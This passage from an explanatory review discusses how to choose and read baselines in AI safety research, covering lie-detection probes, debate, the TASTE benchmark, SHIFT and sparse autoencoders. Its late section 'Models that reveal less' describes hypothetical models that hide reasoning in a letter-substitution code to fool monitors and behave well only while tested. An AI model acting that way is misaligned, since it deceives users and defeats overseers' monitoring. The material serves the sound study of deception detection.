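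Von Klinski and colleagues also tested three other cues that often correlate with truth. A model usually assigns true answers a higher probability than false ones, a character's beliefs usually match the facts, and an honest answer usually complies with the instructions. Each cue suggests a simple baseline, such as a rule that labels every compliant answer true. They built datasets on which such rules give the wrong result. In one, a user asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, is in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, is in square ones. A probe that has learned to detect compliance will score 11 above 13.

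The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for three of the existing probes and a new one. DolusChat is a large dataset that pairs truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt.

| Test | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, contrasting instructions | Cooney and colleagues, "Did you lie?" | DolusChat | von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, different prompts | 0.862 | 0.901 | 0.906 | 0.980 |
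| Role-play, same prompt | 0.438 | 0.328 | 0.901 | 0.976 |
| False answer more likely | 0.399 | 1.000 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| Character believes the false answer | 0.747 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| False answer complies | 0.170 | 0.141 | 0.032 | 1.000 |

The DolusChat probe passed the same-prompt test, perhaps because the prompts in its training data didn't reveal the label either. But it almost always ranked the compliant answer above the true one. Seven of the eight existing probes scored below chance on that test. The eighth did well, but it ranked answers backwards on other tests.

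The new probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because its training data included questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, because it was not trained on those characters. Other misleading cues probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three cue tests but only 0.171 on role-play with the same prompt.

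Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because the user sees the same false content either way. Someone who wants to detect only an intention to mislead would need different labels.

### Debate against a judge alone

A supervisor may also have to judge answers that they can't check, for example because they lack the expertise or haven't seen the sources. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers often compare this with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in 2023 and told the adviser which answer to defend, with the assigned answer being correct in half of the cases.

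Such an adviser can make a judge worse. Suppose a judge who works alone is right 70% of the time. If she follows the adviser on a random half of the questions and ignores it on the rest, her accuracy is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60

A debate that brings the judge to 65% accuracy beats the single adviser by five points, but she would do better with no help. Researchers therefore also need to test the judge alone. The single adviser is still a useful comparison because it resembles how people use chatbots now and helps show the effect of adding an opponent.

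Even a debate that beats both baselines may have helped the judge only by passing on information. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 without seeing the scientific articles behind them, while the AI debaters could cite evidence. The judges might have learned just as much from the evidence alone. To test this, researchers can give judges the quoted passages, or one independent argument for each side, without the debate. *Confirmation bias* reports that giving judges two independent arguments was the strongest baseline in the study that introduced it.

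Two studies from 2024 made these comparisons standard. Khan and colleagues tested advisers of different strengths and found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges and compared debate, consultancy and direct answers on many kinds of task.

Results since then have been mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate has often failed to help when the judge could already see all the relevant information. This is what we would expect if much of debate's benefit in other settings came from giving the judge information it lacked. The paper's own experiments used code and logic problems, whose answers a program can check. One model proposed an answer and another criticised it.

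Debate beat consultancy only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Debate made no difference with two pairings of models, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had a critic to read. Removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the judge's performance, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost. This suggests that the benefit came from the second opinion rather than the exchange between the two sides.

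*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that a single adviser did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.25% to 48.75%. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%. If debate had no effect, changes at least this large would occur about 4% and 7% of the time, respectively, so neither result is strong evidence by itself. Debate experiments should still report each judge's unaided score, because two judges that start at about 85% can end up more than ten points apart.

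### AI models as judges of safety research

If AI models take over more of the research on AI safety, they will have to judge which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher scored higher.

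Guessing scores 50%. The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. Baig and colleagues estimated a human score of 77% by checking how often other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher, scored the same proposal higher. If 77% is the ceiling, Fable 5's normalised gain is (60 − 50) / (77 − 50), or 0.37.

Even this gain could be mostly luck. With 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. If 19 models made one independent guess per pair, the best of them would score about 60% on average. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's results over two prompts and both orders of the proposals, which should reduce the effect of luck somewhat. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that it was not just guessing. It improved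 by the same amount, from 46% to 58%, when it had to score proposals one at a time.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE.

The 77% is also uncertain because it rests on 85 pairs. A more usual measure of agreement gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs. Both figures apply to pairs that Baig and colleagues had filtered for clear preferences. They report in the full paper that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and without filtering. An AI model that often disagrees with one researcher about an ordinary pair of proposals may therefore do no worse than a colleague would.

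The comparison between people and models was also uneven, because the researchers could discuss the proposals and change their minds. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which work.

The models made some of their errors because they often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a test had missed. The instructions had told both people and models not to do this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from those 18, the models improved by 17 percentage points.

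## Choosing a baseline and reading a lost comparison

After a comparison, it is easy to think of reasons why the loser should have won. Researchers can guard against this by choosing their baselines, and deciding what each result would mean, before they see any scores. Suppose a team has trained a linear probe to detect a chatbot's lies. They could proceed as follows:

1. State a claim that a test could refute. "The probe works" is too vague. "The probe catches lies that a reader of the text would miss" could turn out to be false.
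2. List the cheap explanations of a good score. The lies might contain telltale words, the questions might give the answers away, or the probe might have memorised its training examples.
3. Choose a baseline for each explanation. Here these could be a classifier that reads only the text, a judge that sees only the questions, and the same probe trained on random labels.
4. Match the data, access, compute and tuning. If the probe learned from 5,000 labelled answers, the text classifier should get them too. The two should differ only in what the claim is about, which in this case is access to activations.
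5. Develop the baseline as hard as the method. In AuditBench, the simple black-box tools looked useless until somebody improved them.
6. Measure what the method adds to the baseline. A probe that loses to a text monitor may still catch lies that the monitor misses. Kantamneni and colleagues tested for this by adding SAE probes to a quiver of existing methods.
7. Include a planted case that a working method should win. One such case is a pair of identical denials, one true and one false. A probe that can't tell them apart is probably not detecting lies.

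Barez, Haklay and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper that interpretability research should be judged by whether it enables concrete decisions outside the field. Research judged this way has a ready-made baseline, which is how people make those decisions now.

How closely a baseline's resources should match the new method's depends on the claim being tested. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025), by Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, distinguishes two kinds of comparison. In a "fair fight", the baseline gets the same model and data as the new method. For example, if a method uses activations and some examples of honesty to make a model more honest, the baselines are telling the model to be honest, putting the examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on them. In a "no holds barred" comparison, the baseline may also use newly collected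 data. Marks thinks a fair fight is enough to show that an insight is real, even on a toy problem. A company choosing a lie detector needs a no-holds-barred comparison.

In the same essay, Marks adds that beating the baselines a researcher knows is not enough, because someone else may know a stronger one. No one can be sure they have found the strongest baseline, but publishing the task and data lets other people look for it.

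### From claim to baseline

| Claim | Cheap explanation of a good score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation reflects what a model learned | The pattern was already in the input | The same method on networks with random weights |
| Training an SAE found meaningful latents | Some of many random latents will fit by chance | An SAE of the same size and sparsity with random parts |
| A probe reads a property from activations | The probe memorised the labels | The same probe with random labels that repeat across training and test |
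| A description helps people predict a model | Examples would have taught them as much | The examples without the description |
| Steering is a useful way to control a model | An instruction would have done the same | A carefully written prompt, and fine-tuning on the same examples |
| A direction has a specific effect | Any disturbance would have had it | Edits of the same size in random directions |
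| A tool uncovers a hidden goal | The model or its training data would have revealed it | Well-developed questioning, and a search of the data if auditors have it |
| A detector reads something missing from the text | The text gives the answer away | A text monitor with the same training examples |
| Debate helps a judge | The judge needed only the evidence, or no help at all | The judge alone, and the judge with the quoted evidence |

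A method can also tie with one of these baselines because the test is flawed. Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained and random networks, but agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, thinks this more likely shows that automated explanations are still poor. Running the test on a planted case with a perfect set of latents can help to identify the cause. If those latents also fail to beat the baseline, as happened with one of the tests Chanin examined, the test is at fault.

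### A worked comparison

Suppose the team runs its probe and a text monitor on the same 500 answers. Both are right on 375 and both are wrong on 60. Only the probe is right on 40, and only the monitor is right on 25. The probe's accuracy is therefore 83% and the monitor's is 80%.

The two detectors' scores differ only because of the 65 answers on which they disagree. With b = 40, c = 25 and n = 500:

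difference = (b − c) / n = 15/500 = 0.030

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √64.55 / 500 = 0.016

95% interval = 0.030 ± 1.96 × 0.016, or about −0.1 to 6.1 percentage points

The interval includes zero, so the test does not settle which detector is better. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would occur about 8% of the time. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of answers would give a wider interval, from −1.8 to 7.8. Both intervals assume that the answers are independent. If the 500 answers came from only 50 conversations, the true uncertainty could be larger.

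Reporting this result as a tie would be wrong, because the probe could be six points better. If the true rates of disagreement match the observed ones, the team would need about 1,100 answers for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. Whether labelling that many is worthwhile depends on how large a gain would matter. If the probe would be worth running only for a gain of at least seven points, the test already shows fairly clearly that it isn't.

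The same counts limit how much combining the two detectors could help. Someone who always knew which detector to trust would be right on 440 answers, or 88%, so choosing between them can add at most eight percentage points to the monitor's accuracy. A real rule for combining them will add less, and the team should fit it on other data.

### SHIFT and the deleted words

The search for a better baseline changed the interpretation of SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming), one of the best-known practical uses of SAEs. SHIFT removes an unwanted cue from a classifier. Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) and tested it on professional biographies. The classifier had to distinguish nurses from professors, but in its training data all the nurses were women and all the professors were men. A linear probe trained on this data was only 63% accurate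 on a balanced test set, because it had mostly learned to detect gender.

SHIFT starts by finding the SAE latents that most affect the classifier's accuracy. A person inspects them and picks out those unrelated to the task, such as latents for gender. The researcher sets these to zero and can then retrain the probe. The method never needs a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. Marks and his colleagues compared SHIFT with a concept bottleneck, a classifier that must base its decisions on concepts named by people. Marks later called the bottleneck "the only reasonable baseline we could think of" under those conditions.

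Tim Hua came up with another baseline in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025). He deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and then trained an ordinary probe. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. The last column gives accuracy for the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier did worst.

| Method | Layer of the model | Accuracy | Worst group |
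|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the biased data | 4 | 63% | – |
| SHIFT, 55 latents removed | 4 | 88.5% | 76% |
| SHIFT, only the 10 latents at the embeddings | 4 | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT, only the other 45 latents | 4 | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 4 | 93% | – |
| Gendered words deleted | 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Gendered words deleted | 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Probe on balanced data | 4 | 93% | – |

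A token's embedding is the same in every text, so removing latents from the embedding is much like deleting words. Removing ten such latents produced most of SHIFT's improvement, and when those ten were left in, accuracy in the worst group was not far above guessing.

Word deletion matched SHIFT with retraining only at layer 1. At layer 4, which SHIFT used, deletion was 6.5 points behind. If somebody picked layer 1 for its score on the balanced test, they used data that the task is supposed to rule out. But Hua had other evidence that the task was easy. He trained a probe directly on another model's embeddings, using none of its later layers, and the probe reached 92.7% once the gendered words were removed, compared with 89% for a probe trained on balanced data.

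Hua concluded that the biographies were a poor test, not that SHIFT was a bad method. Marks agreed, saying the experiment had shown that SHIFT works as intended, because removing the latents did remove much of the cue, but not that it outperforms simpler methods. He doubted the obvious defence that SHIFT would work on subtler cues where word deletion would fail. If SHIFT succeeded only because it amounts to word deletion, it could fail on those cues too. Saliency maps had turned out to resemble "fancy edge detection", and Marks wrote that he would worry that SHIFT was "fancy token deletion" until someone found a task where it succeeds and deletion fails.

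He suggested a task from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), which automated SHIFT and also applied it to Amazon reviews, where the goal is to separate a review's sentiment from the product type. One version of the automated method chooses latents using a probe trained to detect the unwanted cue. That version can compare SAEs, but it needs the labels that SHIFT was meant to do without. Hua proposed tasks closer to AI safety, such as improving Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still used the biographies to test a new method. It lists six methods for comparison, including two versions of SHIFT, but none that deletes words.

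### What a loss counts against

Marks mentioned Hua's result in a 2025 exchange with Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They were discussing the team's finding that SAE probes did worse than an ordinary linear probe at recognising harmful requests.

Nanda saw this as evidence against SAEs. If SAEs broke activations down into clear and complete concepts, as researchers had hoped, a probe limited to a few of those concepts should have coped better with unfamiliar prompts. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the baseline. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, a question not specific to SAEs. He thought the loss was more evidence of the limits of interpretability as a whole than of a flaw in SAEs, on a task where he saw no strong reason to expect interpretability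 to help.

Nanda answered that this test was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. SAEs had also failed on other tasks, they had known flaws such as missing concepts, and their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. The size of the gap also mattered to him, and he wrote that "I'd have been happy with close but worse performance".

The DeepMind team's probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which supports Nanda's interpretation. Marks's explanation can't account for that part of the loss, because this probe was not limited to a few latents.

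Marks then explained how he interprets a strong baseline in general. It makes the SAE's success less impressive, and it suggests that there are fewer tasks on which interpretability is needed at all. The balance between these depends on the baseline:

- In the auditing game, semantic search could find the documents behind the model's hidden goal. It doesn't use the model's internals, so Marks counted this almost entirely against the need for interpretability.
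- When ordinary probes revealed the same flaws in datasets as SAEs did, he thought the credit mostly moved from SAEs to another interpretability method.
- Word deletion showed that the biographies were easier than he had thought, which made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder cues. But he still believed that interpretability could help when a cue is known and no data separates it from the real task.

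A commenter doubted that this last situation would arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. Marks gives an example in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (2025). If all the X-rays of pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Getting data that separates the two could mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

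In the same essay, Marks predicts that interpretability will lose when a behaviour is easy to produce and to detect in a model's outputs. Ordinary training can usually correct such behaviour, so steering a model with examples of the desired behaviour should do worse than standard methods. This fits what Wu and colleagues found in AxBench. Marks expects interpretability to do better when people can't tell whether an output is good, or can't collect the data that would expose a problem.

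These distinctions are useful, but they also let researchers explain away any loss by saying that the task was wrong. Marks himself calls it odd to start with a tool and look for problems that suit it. Blaming the task is much less convincing if the researchers said beforehand that their method should win on it. DeepMind's team chose its task partly because it thought SAEs might have an advantage there, although it later became less sure of that reasoning.

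### Is a linear probe a rival?

In this exchange, Marks treated linear probes as arguably an interpretability method in one case and as a rival to interpretability in most others, depending on how people use them. He defines interpretability as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. A probe that only sorts prompts into harmful and harmless doesn't require that understanding, but researchers are using a probe to understand something when they check which words activate it and find that it responds to punctuation.

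*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes nearly the same distinction. It reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for using a model's internals to explain its behaviour, and puts other uses, such as monitoring with probes, under "model internals". In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts objects to narrow definitions. He argues that the best interpretability techniques can often improve models directly, so a sceptic who counts only the analysis as interpretability will conclude that the field never improves anything.

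The choice of definition affects which research programme gets credit for a result, but not which claim the result supports. A linear probe reads a model's activations whatever people call it, so an SAE's loss to a probe isn't evidence against using the model's internals. It would be evidence against using them if the SAE lost to a text monitor with the same training data.

### Methods that may need more time

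One general objection to baseline tests is that new methods often lose before they mature. Lin criticised neural search networks that lost to tuned keyword search, but he had to recant when different networks won. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work and argues that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful accounts of their parts. Work towards such a goal could be worthwhile even if it lost every practical comparison for years.

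DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and that some of the field should pursue it. One critic of its position pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. This is a reason to fund undirected research, but it doesn't support a claim that has failed a test. Researchers can keep studying SAEs after baselines outperform them as detectors, as long as nobody presents SAEs as the best detectors.

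The size of the gap between a method and its baseline also matters. Marks compares interpretability to neuroscience, which some people hoped would produce a truth serum. As far as he knows, neuroscience has produced nothing that works better than alcohol. It might be one discovery away from beating alcohol or much further, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

Several kinds of evidence would justify more work on a method that has lost. The gap might shrink as models grow or the method improves, as it did when newer steering methods caught up with prompting. Researchers might find the cause of the failure and fix it, as Yu and colleagues did for influence functions. The method might also beat the baseline on the planted case, or reliably get some cases right that the baseline gets wrong. DeepMind's team says it is very hard to tell a fixable flaw from a fundamental one, so it recommends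 deadlines. It gives exploratory work about two weeks to show promise, and advises against extending that more than once unless the work has led to a successful test on an objective task.

### Discovering the unexpected

SAEs can reveal things nobody was looking for, and it isn't obvious what to compare such a discovery with. While using SAEs to study why models make things up, two researchers supervised by DeepMind's team came across latents related to whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make a model invent an answer, or say it didn't know the answer to an easy question.

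But other methods also lead to discoveries. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) credits prompting with most of the major discoveries about language models, including the finding that models do better at maths when told to "think step by step". It says that interpretability has so far "largely confirmed hypotheses we've already formulated". The latents for known facts are a counterexample. The paper's list of successes also leaves out the prompting that led nowhere, so it can't show which method finds more for the same effort. It does suggest a baseline in which equally skilled researchers spend the same time prompting the model.

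Researchers could test this fairly by planting several surprises in a model, giving two teams the same number of hours, and counting each team's correct findings and false leads. The auditing game came close, but DeepMind's team noted that some of its solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search", because the auditors had training data that contained suspicious documents.

Discovery may also account for less of interpretability's value than this objection implies. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He expects most of the rest to come from supervising how a model thinks when no available data can separate good reasoning from bad.

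### Models that reveal less

Black-box methods may win today because current models are bad at hiding things. Marks imagines a chatbot that praises a user's joke while its written reasoning, in a simple letter-substitution code, calls the joke stale. A monitor that couldn't read the code would see only the praise. He also describes a model that behaves well until it sees proof that it is no longer being tested, so every test of its behaviour would give a reassuring result.

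These are good reasons to doubt that black-box methods will keep working, but white-box methods could fail too. In AuditBench, stronger training against confession turned the white-box tools' average benefit into a small loss. To support the objection, researchers would need to show that the black-box baseline gets worse faster than the white-box method as models become more capable or secretive. They can test this now by running both on a series of models that differ in capability or secretiveness.

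Another option is to handicap the baseline to simulate future conditions. DeepMind's team suggests simulating a model too advanced for people to understand by letting only a weaker model, not the investigators, read its outputs. The handicap has to match a limit that people will really face, so it isn't valid to rule out prompting a chat model just because prompting outperforms the method being tested.

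Sometimes there is nothing suitable to test yet. The team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, but finds the problem hard to study productively because it is so unsure what those models will look like. It usually recommends waiting in such cases.
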